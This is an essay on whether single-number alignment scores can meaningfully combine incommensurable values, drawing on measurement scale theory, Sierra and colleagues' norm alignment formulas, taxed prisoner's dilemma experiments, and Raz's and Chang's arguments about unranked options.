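# Incommensurable values and single-number alignment scores

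## What an alignment score assumes about values

An alignment score is a single number meant to measure how well something serves one or more values. Researchers compute these scores for rules, policies and AI systems. Most scores combine several separate results, one for each value. Two bodies of theory bear on whether combining them makes sense. Measurement theory studies what numbers can express about things in the world. The philosophy of incommensurable values studies values that have no common unit for comparing amounts of one with amounts of another.

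Suppose a hospital has to choose between two AI assistants for its staff, and a panel rates each from 0 to 10 on privacy and on security.

| | Privacy | Security | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| System B | 5 | 5 | 5 |

On the averages, A wins. To get there the hospital performed a scalar aggregation: it combined results for several values into one number. The usual method is a weighted sum,

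score = (weight of privacy × privacy) + (weight of security × security),

where a weight fixes how much one unit of a value counts against one unit of another. A plain average sets both weights to one half, so that one extra point of security exactly makes up for the loss of one point of privacy. The panel never said that. The equal weights came in with the averaging, and the result depends on them. A leads B by four points on privacy and trails by two on security, so A stays ahead only while a point of privacy counts for more than half a point of security. The average also drops information that the hospital might want: a system with 6 on both values would get the same figure as A, whose security is poor.

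### Scale types

Whether it makes sense to add a 9 and a 3 depends on what the panel's numbers represent. The standard vocabulary for this comes from a dispute over whether human sensation can be measured. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated the question for seven years, using as its test case a loudness scale that the psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped to devise. The nineteen members failed to agree. One of them held that a numerical law about sensation was meaningless until someone defined what it meant to add sensations. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by which changes to the numbers leave the scale as good as before.

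| Scale | Allowed change | Example | What survives the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any change that preserves order | positions in a race | who is ahead of whom |
| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | temperature in Celsius | order, and comparisons of differences |
| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | length | order, differences, and "twice as much" |

(Stevens had a fourth type, the nominal scale, for numbers that serve only as names, like those on football shirts.)

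Race positions are ordinal. One could relabel the first three finishers 1, 10 and 11 without losing information, because positions don't measure the gaps between runners. Celsius is an interval scale. Converting to Fahrenheit multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32, which keeps equal differences equal (10, 20 and 30 °C become 50, 68 and 86 °F) but changes ratios. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that something at 60 °C is not twice as hot as something at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit the same two readings are 140 and 86. Length has a real zero, so only the choice of unit is arbitrary.

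Ratings by people are harder to interpret. According to the same encyclopedia entry, when subjects rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, there is no reason at the outset to think that the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 6 to 7. The same problem applies to the hospital panel's ratings.

### The test of meaningfulness

A numerical claim describes the world only if it stays true under every allowed change. Adams, Fagot and Robinson built a formal theory on this idea in *A Theory of Appropriate Statistics*. In their theory, a statistic is appropriate for a given statement when no allowed change can alter the statement's truth. A 1987 definition by Marcus-Roberts and Roberts, reproduced on the site Open Measure, also covers false statements. It calls a statement meaningful if its truth or falsity doesn't change, so "Ice is hotter than steam" is meaningful because it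 is false on any thermometer.

"The average is higher" fails the test when the data are ordinal. If the panel's ratings record only order, the hospital may replace every 9 with an 8 and every 3 with a 1, and leave the 5s alone. System A then has an 8 and a 1, which average 4.5, and falls behind B, which averages 5, though neither system has changed. *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* retells an example by Roberts in which two groups are rated on a five-point scale. When he rescored the points from 5 down to 1 as 200, 100, 50, 20 and 3, the group that had been behind came out ahead, with a mean of 101 against 100. A comparison of the groups' medians would not have changed, because the middle rating stays in the middle under any rescoring that preserves order.

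Medians are less useful when the ratings are for different values. To take a median across privacy and security ratings, the hospital has to rank them together, so it must already know that a 5 on privacy ranks level with a 5 on security. If it does not know this, it may relabel each column separately, as long as the order within the column stays the same. The only conclusion that holds under every such relabeling is that A is ahead on privacy and B is ahead on security.

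Better ratings within each column do not cure this. Let privacy and security each sit on a proper interval scale. The hospital may still triple the security numbers, just as it may switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit. A then has 9 and 9, B has 5 and 15, and B wins by 10 to 9. What the average needs is a fixed rate of exchange between the two units. (Luce and Tukey showed in 1964 that the ordering of joint effects can sometimes supply one, under conditions that values may or may not meet.)

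Stevens was relaxed about this problem. He granted averages of ordinal data a "pragmatic sanction" because they often lead to fruitful results, though he noted that a mean misleads to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. If a system C rated 4 on privacy and 2 on security, A would beat it on both, and no relabelling or choice of positive weights could reverse that. For alignment scores, these choices can change the ranking only when one system does better on one value and worse on another, and those are the cases for which people most want a score.

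Some statisticians reject the whole approach. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that designers of statistical software have followed Stevens's categories and ignored the classical criticisms. Other critics had argued that statistical procedures make assumptions about how data are distributed and can be run on numbers of any origin. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, traces the dispute to two views of measurement. In the representational view, numbers must mirror relations among the objects. In the operational view, a quantity is whatever a well-specified procedure yields, and it is judged by whether it predicts anything useful. Hand counts quality-of-life scales as operational.

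An operationalist can easily defend the hospital's 6 and 5, because they are averages of a panel's ratings and that is what "alignment score" means in this hospital. But on that definition, the two scores alone don't show that A serves privacy and security better than B does. The hospital would need further evidence that the average predicts something it cares about, such as complaints or breaches. Hand also warns that proxies people use for control may distort the aims they stand for, and gives school league tables and the assessment of British university research as examples.

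In *Measured Inference*, Mayo-Wilson takes a middle position in this nearly eighty-year-old controversy. He argues that even if scale types placed no limit on statistics, they would still matter for scientific inference, where someone has to connect a statistical hypothesis to a broader research hypothesis. That seems right for alignment scores, because people publish them to say something about systems and values, and the test applies when they do.

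### Plural values, incommensurable values and unranked options

The exchange rate may be missing only because the panel failed to find a unit that privacy and security share. Some philosophers deny that such a unit exists, and their claim is easy to confuse with similar ones. The philosopher Ruth Chang separates six ideas called "incommensurability", and her *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) is the best guide to the ones that matter for scores.

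Value pluralism is the view that there are many values and that they do not reduce to one. One value reduces to another if having the first is nothing more than having the second. In Chang's example, a painting's beauty would reduce to pleasure if it consisted only in pleasing the people who look at the painting. Jeremy Bentham thought all values reduce to pleasure in this way, but most philosophers find that implausible.

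A different claim is that the values are incommensurable, meaning that no interval or ratio scale measures both. If fairness and pleasure are incommensurable, nobody can truly say that fairness is 20 units more valuable than pleasure. Chang distinguishes a weak form, in which no single unit measures all values, from a strong form, in which no two values share a unit. Under the weak form, the hospital's average could still be meaningful if privacy and security share a unit, but a single number meant to cover human values in general could not.

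The third claim is about options, the things people choose between, such as careers, policies or AI systems. Two options are unranked if neither is better and they are not equally good. Joseph Raz's example is a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where slightly improving the legal career does not seem to make it the better option.

The existence of many values does not entail that they lack a common unit or that any options are unranked. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a paper on steering language models toward chosen values, accepts that there are multiple irreducible values and still treats them as measurable, giving each target value an intensity. The paper shows that pluralism is compatible with measurement, but it does not supply a common unit, because each value has its own scale and there is no way to convert between them. Options can still be ranked without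 a common unit. Greek mathematicians found that no ratio of whole numbers relates the diagonal of a square to its side, yet the diagonal is visibly longer. In the hospital example, A ranks above C because it is better on both counts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) points out that if two options have no ranking relative to each other, no interval or ratio scale can hold both. A convincing example of two such options would therefore be strong evidence against a common unit, far stronger than a long list of values.

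Conflict between values does not prove that they are incommensurable, because options that share a common unit can also conflict. Isaiah Berlin applied the word "incommensurable" to values that people cannot fully realize together, such as justice and mercy. But a household that cannot afford both a new roof and a holiday also faces a conflict, even though both have a price in money.

Chang adds that one thing can be better than another only in some respect, which she calls the covering consideration. Two careers may be incomparable in well-being, for example, while one plainly offers more economic security. "Better aligned" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the respect. If Chang is right, it also follows that values have no fixed order of importance apart from the choices in which they figure. Her example is an emergency room doctor who could save more lives by working twenty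 hours a day, but who works sixteen and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. She can do this without misjudging the value of a life, because what matters in her choice is a balance of things, and in that choice a meal can count for more. A weight that stays the same in every situation cannot reflect how a value's importance changes from one choice to another.

Writers in this literature use "incommensurable" in different senses, which is a nuisance. Raz uses it for two options when neither is better and they are not equally good. The 2021 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry recommended reserving the word for values without a common scale, but the revision by Andersson and Hsieh (2025) adopts Raz's usage. Chang uses the word to mean the lack of a common unit, which at least keeps the question about units separate from the question about rankings.

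### Completeness

The assumption that there are no unranked options has a name. Completeness says that of any two options, one is better or they are equally good. Writing x ≽ y for "x is at least as good as y", it requires that for all x and y,

x ≽ y or y ≽ x.

Giving every option a single number and treating higher as better assumes completeness, meaning that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. This follows because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Completeness is a much weaker assumption than a common unit. A purely ordinal score of overall goodness would satisfy it, even though the size of the gaps between scores would have no meaning.

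Completeness has serious defenders. Some think that options which seem unranked do have a ranking that people don't know. Others, among them Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, argue from the logic of comparative words that, for any adjective F, one of any two things is at least as F as the other. John Broome and others attribute the apparent lack of ranking to vagueness, like that of the border between bald and not bald. Chang rejects completeness but holds that some such options are still comparable, through a fourth relation that she calls parity. If completeness holds, the hospital's problem is to discover the true order of A and B, and a better score might do that. If completeness fails for this pair, any single score will wrongly rank one option above the other or treat them as equal.

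### How alignment research treats value

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how common such assumptions are. They started from four canonical papers largely about training AI systems on human feedback, each with more than 1,000 citations. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these four, ordered them by citation count, and kept the 94 that treated value alignment as a central concern. Two of five co-authors then read each paper and answered thirteen questions about it.

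| Question | Result for the 94 papers | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Are values measurable? | 90% treat them so | 88.8% |
| Does the paper define value? | 79% neither define nor describe it | 75.1% |
| Preferences or principles? | 82% preferences, 9% principles | 85.5% |
| Does it use utility maximization? | 87% do, openly or implicitly | 84.2% |
| One value or many? | shown in a chart, with no percentage in the text | 54.0% |

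Together, the first two rows show that most of this literature measures something it does not define. It usually records which of two responses to the same prompt a person or another language model prefers.

The last row is of little use because agreement was only 54.0%, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.218 out of a possible 1. The wording of the question may partly explain this. Smart and colleagues define pluralism as the view that value has more than one dimension and that these "cannot be flattened", which combines a claim about the number of values with a claim that they lack a common unit. A paper that rates responses for helpfulness and for harmlessness and then adds the ratings recognizes two values but flattens them, so a careful rater could answer either way.

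Smart and colleagues bring the same confusion to their reading of other work. They call Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of basic values "ultimately monistic" because people settle conflicts among those values by a hierarchy of importance. *VALUEFLOW* uses the same theory as a framework for value pluralism. On Chang's distinctions, *VALUEFLOW*'s reading is more convincing, since a hierarchy ranks several values without reducing them to one. Smart and colleagues also overreach in holding that optimizing for preferences commits a researcher to monism. A utility function, which assigns each option a number to be maximized, requires a complete ranking of the options, but any number of values can underlie that ranking.

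The 87% is, however, useful evidence about completeness, though the way the sample was collected weakens it. Three of the four seed papers have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, so the papers that cite them were likely to lean toward preferences and utility, and the 2024 cut-off leaves out most of the recent work on plural values. Work in the preference and utility tradition often assumes completeness before anyone computes a score. Many of the datasets mark one response as "chosen" and the other as "rejected", so a rater who thinks that neither is better, but that they are not equally good either, cannot record that judgment.

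## A taxed game and the alignment degree of a norm

The hospital started from ratings that a panel had already made. In *Value alignment*, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) tried to define an alignment score from scratch, for rules instead of products. They first presented the work at a workshop in 2019. They score norms in a multiagent system, which is an environment shared by several people or programs. A norm is a rule that changes which actions are allowed or what those actions bring about. One of their examples is a 20% income tax. Without the tax, a worker who has x before payday has x plus a salary afterwards, and with it the worker has x plus 0.8 of a salary.

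### From preferences to a score

Sierra and colleagues describe the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. For each agent and each value, a preference function assigns a number to every pair of states:

Prf(s, s′), between −1 and 1.

A positive number means that, with respect to this value, the agent prefers the new state s′ to the old state s. A negative number means the reverse, and zero means the agent is indifferent. The size of the number represents the strength of the preference, which an ordinal scale could not show.

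A path is a sequence of steps, each starting where the last one ended. To get the alignment degree of a norm with a value, one takes every path that is possible with the norm in force, adds up the preferences for all the steps, and divides by the number of steps:

Algn(norm, value) = (sum of Prf over all steps of all paths) ÷ (total number of steps).

All but the smallest worlds have too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues propose randomly sampling paths of a fixed length. They weight every path and every step equally, though they mention that one might give more weight to likely paths or to the distant future.

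The result is an average change per step, and it is easy to misread as a level. With a preference function that compares the two states, a society that stays perfectly equal gets zero for equality, and so does a society that stays exactly as unequal as it was. Nor is the alignment degree the effect of the norm. If a society is growing more equal for reasons of its own, a norm that does nothing at all will have a positive alignment degree. To see what a norm contributes, one has to compare it with another norm, and for this Sierra and colleagues define relative alignment as a difference:

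RAlgn(norm 1 / norm 2, value) = Algn(norm 1, value) − Algn(norm 2, value).

All of this concerns one value. In a footnote they raise what is in effect the hospital's question: if an agent prefers a change more strongly for its security than for its privacy, what is its preference with respect to both? They leave the choice of function open, but offer the arithmetic mean as one that works well:

Prf(s, s′) for a set of values = (sum of Prf(s, s′) over the values) ÷ (number of values).

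The mean "works well" only in the narrow sense that, with several agents and several values, averaging each agent's values first and then averaging across agents gives the same result as the opposite order. A weighted mean in which security counts nine times as much as privacy also has this property, provided that every agent uses the same weights. Sierra and colleagues grant that other averages would also work. This property is therefore no reason to weight the values equally.

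### Three taxes on a prisoner's dilemma

To try out the definition, they simulated a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always pays the individual player more, yet both do better if both cooperate. They compared three norms: no tax, an incremental tax that takes 3 from a payoff of 6 and 5 from a payoff of 9, and a fixed tax of one third. The tax money leaves the game. After tax, players A and B receive these amounts in a round:

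| Choices in the round | No tax | Incremental tax | Fixed tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0 and 9 | 0 and 4 | 0 and 6 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 9 and 0 | 4 and 0 | 6 and 0 |
| Both defect | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |

A state of this world is the pair of the players' accumulated fortunes. The value is equality, and Sierra and colleagues give player A four possible readings of it. Two quantities are enough to define all four. Let g be the gap between the two fortunes divided by the larger one, so 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one player has everything. Let r be a player's gain in the round as a share of that player's new fortune. If the fortune shrinks, r is minus the loss as a share of the old fortune. A prime marks the state after the round.

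| Reading | Player A's preference |
|---|---|
| Strict equality | g − g′ |
| Gain discounted for inequality | (1 − g′) × r of A |
| Relative gain | (r of A − r of B) ÷ 2 |
| Pure gain | r of A |

The names in this table do not come from the paper. The paper describes the third reading as a preference for personal gain only if equality is not lower, but the formula doesn't fit that description. If both players have 10 and A alone gains 9, equality falls, yet A's preference for the change is +0.24. The formula measures whether A is growing faster than B. The fourth reading ignores equality by the paper's own account, so it is odd to call it a reading of equality.

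Each simulated player picked at random from the choices open to them, which could be cooperation only, defection only, or both. For every combination, Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 paths of ten rounds and ranked the three norms for player A.

| Reading | A always cooperates, B random | A random, B always cooperates | A random, B always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | incremental tax best | incremental tax best | incremental tax best |
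| Gain discounted for inequality | all tie | all tie | incremental tax best |
| Relative gain | all tie | all tie | incremental tax best |
| Pure gain | no tax, then fixed, then incremental | all tie | no tax and incremental tie, fixed last |

When A always defected and B played at random, the first three readings gave the same results as in the first column. When both players chose at random, all three norms tied on every reading.

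In the first column, the incremental tax is the best norm under strict equality and the worst under pure gain, with the same players and the same taxes. So we can't say how well a tax serves equality until someone has chosen a formula, and that choice can determine which tax ranks first. This isn't a problem of incommensurable values, since only one value is officially in play.

Sierra and colleagues published these orderings without the alignment degrees behind them, and they don't say how close two norms had to be to count as tied. They also don't give the players' starting wealth, which matters because all four formulas use ratios of fortunes. If both players start with nothing, a fixed tax of one third shrinks every fortune by the same proportion and leaves every ratio unchanged, so no tax and the fixed tax must tie on all four readings. But the reported results for pure gain separate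 them in two of the three columns, so either the players started with some money or the simulation used a convention that the paper doesn't mention.

The same feature makes pure gain a strange measure of how much a player gains. A player who starts from nothing and earns the same amount every round scores 1 in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on, for an average of 0.29 over ten rounds, whether the amount is 9 or 1.

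### Adding up the steps

The alignment degree is a sum of steps divided by a count, so it matters whether the steps can sensibly be added. Changes in height can be added. Someone who climbs 100 metres and then 200 ends up 300 metres higher, and any other route between the same two points gives the same total.

Under strict equality, each step contributes g − g′, the gap before the step minus the gap after it. The intermediate gaps cancel, so the total for a path is the gap at its start minus the gap at its end. These preferences are differences between positions on a single scale, as an interval scale requires.

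Pure gain does not behave this way. If A's wealth goes from 10 to 20 and then to 40, each step scores 0.5, for a total of 1. If it goes from 10 to 40 directly, the score is 0.75. A fall from 40 back to 10 scores −0.75, so the round trip from 10 to 20 to 40 and back to 10 scores +0.25 in total, even though A ends where it began. These scores can't be differences in worth between states, because such differences always sum to zero around a loop. Wealth never falls in the taxed game, so this loop can't occur there, but the definition also covers worlds in which it can. The discounted and relative readings contain the same ratio and fail in the same way.

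Each pure-gain figure is a valid percentage on its own, but adding the figures causes problems. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of new to old wealth would fix the sums, since doubling twice would then count exactly as much as quadrupling once. However, the logarithm has no upper limit, so it would not fit between −1 and 1.

A less obvious problem is that strict equality's total over a path must lie between −1 and 1, however long the path is, and the definition divides this total by the number of steps. The alignment degree for strict equality must therefore lie between −0.1 and 0.1 over ten rounds, and between −0.01 and 0.01 over a hundred. A score that rewards A for each round's earnings can stay near 1 however many rounds there are. Alignment degrees can therefore have different ranges even when every preference function has the same range.

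### Equality against gain

Sierra and colleagues never combine two values in their experiment. The following example, which is not theirs, combines two for one simple game. Player A cooperates in all ten rounds and B defects in five of them. Both start with nothing, which counts as perfect equality. A and B finish with 30 and 75 under no tax, 15 and 35 under the incremental tax, and 20 and 50 under the fixed tax. The equality column below uses the strict reading. The table measures gain as A's average net payoff per round divided by 9, the highest payoff in the game, because this measure does add up from round to round.

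| Norm | Equality | A's gain | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | −0.060 | 0.333 | 0.137 |
| Incremental tax | −0.057 | 0.167 | 0.055 |
| Fixed tax | −0.060 | 0.222 | 0.081 |

No tax ranks best by the mean, and the incremental tax ranks worst. No tax beats the fixed tax for any positive weights, because the two tie on equality and no tax is better on A's gain. Whether it beats the incremental tax depends on how the two values are scaled, because the incremental tax is 0.0029 better on equality and 0.167 worse on gain. The incremental tax overtakes no tax only if the equality scores are multiplied by more than about 58.

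The range from −1 to 1 does not rule this out. Multiplying the equality scores by 58 would take them far outside the range, but leaving them unchanged and dividing the gain scores by 58 has the same effect and keeps all the scores inside it. The range limits the values of each preference function, but it does not require a full point of equality to matter as much as a full point of gain. Nothing else in the definition fixes the factor either.

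A factor of 58 does not make the lead of no tax safe, because much of the factor comes from dividing the final inequality by the number of rounds. If the players went on for a hundred rounds in the same proportions, A's average gain would not change, but the definition would divide the same final inequality by 100 instead of 10, and the factor would rise to about 583. If equality were scored by the final gap without dividing, the factor would fall to about 6. The implied exchange rate between equality and money therefore depends on how long the game lasts, which presumably nobody wants.

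### Leaving the aggregation open

Sierra and colleagues acknowledge the underlying assumption in a footnote, where they write that consequentialism "eventually commits to commensurable values" and add that "one needs not commit to any particular aggregation function". They say a single system may allow several ways to aggregate, several variables to observe and several ways to score them. In their conclusion, they list the choice of aggregation functions as future work.

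The experiment can fairly be defended because every ordering it reports concerns one reading of one value, so no published result depends on an exchange rate. One can also argue that the people who will live under the norms should choose the weights, and that a general framework should leave them unspecified.

However, the footnote is too strong as a claim about consequentialism, at least if "commensurable" means having a common unit. A consequentialist judges acts and rules by their outcomes, but those outcomes need not all lie on one scale. Someone can care only about outcomes and still hold that one outcome is better for privacy, another is better for security, and neither is better overall. Sierra and colleagues go beyond consequentialism by requiring every aggregation to return a number between −1 and 1, which brings in completeness before anyone chooses a weight.

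They also suggest a bad way to choose the aggregation function. In their questions for later research, they ask how to compute the optimal function, which they define as the one that gives the highest alignment. Taken literally, this definition picks whichever function makes the existing norms look best. In the example above, having no tax scores 0.137 by the mean and 0.333 if only A's gain counts, so the search would ignore equality.

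Later work has not settled the matter. A few years afterwards, Osman, the second author, wrote in *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023) that nobody had yet proposed a foundational computational model of human values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) starts more cautiously, treating alignment as only a ranking for each value, but then combines the values in a weighted sum.

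In *Measuring Value Alignment*, Barez and Torr (2023) took the mean. They restated the alignment degree for AI systems modelled as Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. They made one change to the formula, perhaps unintentionally, by averaging within each path first and then across paths. This makes no difference when the paths are of equal length. But if one path has a single step that scores 1 and another has nine steps that all score 0, Sierra and colleagues' formula gives 0.1, while Barez and Torr's gives 0.5.

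Barez and Torr's example is a car that can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. Under the norm "always drive slow", the car stays safe, nothing changes, and the alignment with safety is 0. Under "drive fast when safe", it is about −0.22. The ordering is sensible, but a 0 can mislead when the score measures change, since a car that remained in the accident state would also get 0 for every step. They name efficiency as a second value but never score it, so the example never averages alignment across values. They concede in a footnote that preferences might not be additive, and they list the lack of empirical validation among the limits of the formalism.

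### Searching for the best norms

Nieves Montes and Carles Sierra, the first author of the original paper, went further in three papers. In the first, Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, they returned to the prisoner's dilemma without the taxes and replaced the preference functions with ones less sensitive to the particular payoffs. Personal gain became a value in its own right. They ranked the four possible payoffs and placed them at equal distances between −1 and 1, which turns an order into an interval scale by decree. For equality they used

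1 − 2 × (difference between the fortunes) ÷ (sum of the fortunes),

applied only to the state after each round. If one puts the final fortunes of the ten-round example into this formula, the incremental tax leads no tax by 0.057, twenty times the earlier margin, and equality needs stretching by a factor of only about 3 for the incremental tax to win. Both formulas are reasonable measures of equality, and both keep each preference between −1 and 1.

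In the 2020 paper, Montes and Sierra gave each player one value instead of combining the values. They then looked for an alignment equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can raise their own alignment by changing strategy alone. When each strategy is a fixed probability of cooperating, and one player cares about gain and the other about equality, the only equilibrium is for both to defect every time. The gain-seeker defects whatever the other player does, and the other player keeps things equal by defecting too. If both switched to cooperation, the gain-seeker would do better without reducing equality. This analysis needs no exchange rate between the values because each player compares only their own scores, so tripling one player's scores would not affect the result.

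Exchange rates reappeared in work on designing norms. In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2021) simulated a society of 200 agents with random starting wealth between 0 and 100. Ten of the agents try to evade taxes. Each round, the authorities collect taxes at rates that depend on which fifth of the wealth ranking an agent is in, invest the money at a 5% return, and redistribute it. They also catch and fine some evaders. The tax rates, the shares paid out, the chance of being caught and the size of the fine are adjustable. A genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate tax systems and repeatedly combines the better ones, searches for the settings with the highest alignment.

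This definition of alignment differs from the 2019 one in two ways. It depends on the final state after ten rounds, averaged over 500 simulated paths, and it reflects the viewpoint of an outside policy-maker instead of an individual agent. Using the final state avoids the problem of adding steps. Equality is 1 minus twice the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. Fairness means that evaders should end up poor, and is measured as twice the proportion of evaders in the poorest fifth, minus 1.

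To compare results across the two values, Montes and Sierra introduced value compatibility. Two values are compatible to degree d under a set of norms if the norms' alignment with each value is at least d. The best norms for equality scored 0.95 on equality but −0.28 on fairness. The best norms for fairness scored 0.93 on fairness and 0.60 on equality. They concluded that pursuing equality harms fairness, while pursuing fairness is somewhat consistent with equality.

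Montes and Sierra introduced the aggregation function a year later, in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (2022). Using the same society, they multiplied the two scores and added a minus sign when both were negative, so that two negative scores wouldn't give a positive result. They called this a demanding position, since the product is high only when both scores are high. They also searched for the norms that maximize the lower of the two scores, and reported how a society without taxes would score.

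| Norms chosen to maximize | Equality | Fairness | Product score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Product score | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| The lower of the two | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| (No taxes) | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 |

The first and last rows show that the norms chosen for equality do better than no taxes on both equality and fairness, yet their product score is worse, −0.26 against −0.22. A weighted sum with positive weights would always score them higher. The product can score them lower because, when fairness is negative, any increase in equality lowers the product.

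Multiplying has one advantage over adding, which is that it needs no common unit. If someone triples all the equality scores, every product triples too and the order stays the same. But multiplying does need a meaningful zero for each value, and these zeros have no special meaning. Equality is zero at a Gini index of 0.5, and fairness is zero when half of the evaders are in the poorest fifth, only because Montes and Sierra stretched a range from 0 to 1 into a range from −1 to 1. If they had multiplied the scores on the original range, the norms chosen for equality would have scored 0.35 and the society without taxes 0.13, which is the correct order.

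The same arbitrary zero undermines the 2021 paper's conclusion. A fairness score of −0.28 means that 36% of the evaders ended up in the poorest fifth. Without taxes the figure is about 20%, as expected if evaders are scattered at random. So Montes and Sierra mistook a negative score for a harm, when by their own measure the norms chosen for equality had made this society fairer.

Maximizing the lower alignment avoids multiplication, but it works only if 0.74 on equality is as good as 0.74 on fairness. Montes and Sierra fix the range partly to allow such comparisons. In the 2021 paper they call a fixed scale necessary for comparing alignment across values, and in the 2022 paper they say that without bounds it would be hard to tell which value the norms pursue more aggressively. But bounds alone don't make the scores comparable. If equality is scored as 1 minus the Gini index, which also stays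 between −1 and 1, the norms in the fourth row have 0.87 on equality and 0.74 on fairness, and those in the third row have 0.86 and 0.88. The third row then has the higher minimum.

Comparisons within one value are more reliable. Montes and Sierra also use the Shapley value to divide the credit for a result among the individual rules. It averages what each rule adds over all the orders in which the rules could be introduced. For the norms chosen for equality, the tax rates account for 0.50 of the 0.61 improvement over no taxes. That share, about four fifths, would stay the same if the equality scale had a different zero or unit.

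In the equality and fairness columns, all four tax systems do better than the society without taxes, and none of the four does better than another on both values. A policy-maker could therefore reject the untaxed society without aggregating the two values, but would still have to choose among the other four. These look like points on or near a Pareto front, the set of options that cannot be improved on one value without loss on another. In *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) search for norms with multi-objective evolutionary algorithms, which are related to the genetic algorithm and can keep several such options instead of ranking them in a single order.

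## Choosing between two careers and the argument against a common scale

The policy-maker with four tax systems, none of which beats another on both equality and fairness, may only need the right weights for those two values. Or there may be no right weights, because some of the systems are unranked. Joseph Raz made the best-known case for unranked options in the 1980s, in the paper "Value Incommensurability: Some Preliminaries" and the book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986).

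A person choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinetist has different reasons for each, perhaps service to fellow citizens for law and aesthetic value for music. If the two careers were equally good, a legal career with slightly higher pay should be better than the career in music, but it doesn't seem to be.

Raz calls such options incommensurable, and his test for them is a failure of transitivity. "Taller than" is transitive because if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cy, then Ann is taller than Cy. "Equally good" is also transitive, but "neither better nor worse" is not. The improved legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one, and the musical one is neither better nor worse than the original legal career, yet the improved legal career is better than the original. "Better than" remains transitive, so someone who judges the careers as Raz does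 is not ranking them in a cycle.

### The small-improvement test

*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) calls this reasoning the "Small-Improvement Argument". The idea predates Raz. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a hint of it, applied to preferences, in Leonard Savage's 1954 work, and a full version in a 1958 paper by Duncan Luce, who credited Howard Raiffa. Let L be the legal career, L+ the same career with slightly better pay, and M the career in music.

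1. L is neither better nor worse than M.
2. L+ is better than L.
3. L+ is not better than M.
4. Therefore L and M are not equally good, and so they are unranked.

The argument also assumes that anything better than one of two equally good options is better than the other, which few people would deny. The improvement has to be small only to keep the third line believable, since a legal career with ten times the pay might well be better than the career in music.

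If the three judgments are correct, no single numerical scale can represent them. Suppose v gives every career a number, and that one career has a higher number than another exactly when it is better.

1. Neither L nor M is better, so v(L) = v(M).
2. L+ is better than L, so v(L+) > v(L).
3. Hence v(L+) > v(M), which would make L+ better than M, and it is not.

The proof doesn't use units or the size of any gap, so it rules out a purely ordinal score as well as an interval scale. It also applies however the number is computed. Suppose the policy-maker thinks neither the tax system chosen for equality nor the one chosen for fairness is better, and would still think so after a gain of 0.001 in equality. Then no sum, product or minimum of the two scores can represent her judgment.

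A number can still do a weaker job. If L gets 1, M gets 1.5 and L+ gets 2, the numbers correctly put L+ ahead of L. They also put M ahead of L and behind L+, which nobody judged to be true. So a score can preserve every genuine ranking and add false ones, and someone who sees only the score can't tell which are which. (A set of weightings avoids this if one option counts as better only when every weighting in the set agrees.)

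### Refusing to set a price

Raz also argued that some goods exist only for people who refuse to put a price on them. Most married people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz explains that believing companionship and money to be incommensurable is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. In *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*, Chang describes Raz's parallel claim that a person who lacks these reactions cannot be a friend and has some different kind of relationship with others.

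Raz rejects the familiar idea that friendship is worth more than money, because it would mean that anyone who gave up companionship for money was acting against reason. In his view, such people have chosen another kind of life, which may be fulfilling in many ways but leaves them unable to have companions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang objects that whether two goods are incommensurable would then depend on which social conventions a person has joined.

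Indignation is poor evidence that two options are unranked, because a person who thought friendship far more valuable than any sum of money would be just as indignant. People also accept well-paid work that takes them away from their families for a month without feeling insulted. The offer itself seems to cause the offence, because it treats the marriage as something for sale. Raz may be right about what companionship requires, but the career example gives better support for unranked options. His observation does explain why people might reject an exchange rate calculated from their forced choices between friends and money, even if the arithmetic was correct.

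### Ignorance and vagueness

Philosophers who agree that the careers are hard to rank disagree about why, and their explanations have different consequences for a score.

| Explanation | What is true of the two careers | A score that puts law ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | one is better or they are exactly equal, but nobody knows which | may be right, though nobody can tell |
| Vagueness | it is neither true nor false that law is better | picks one of several permissible meanings of "better" |
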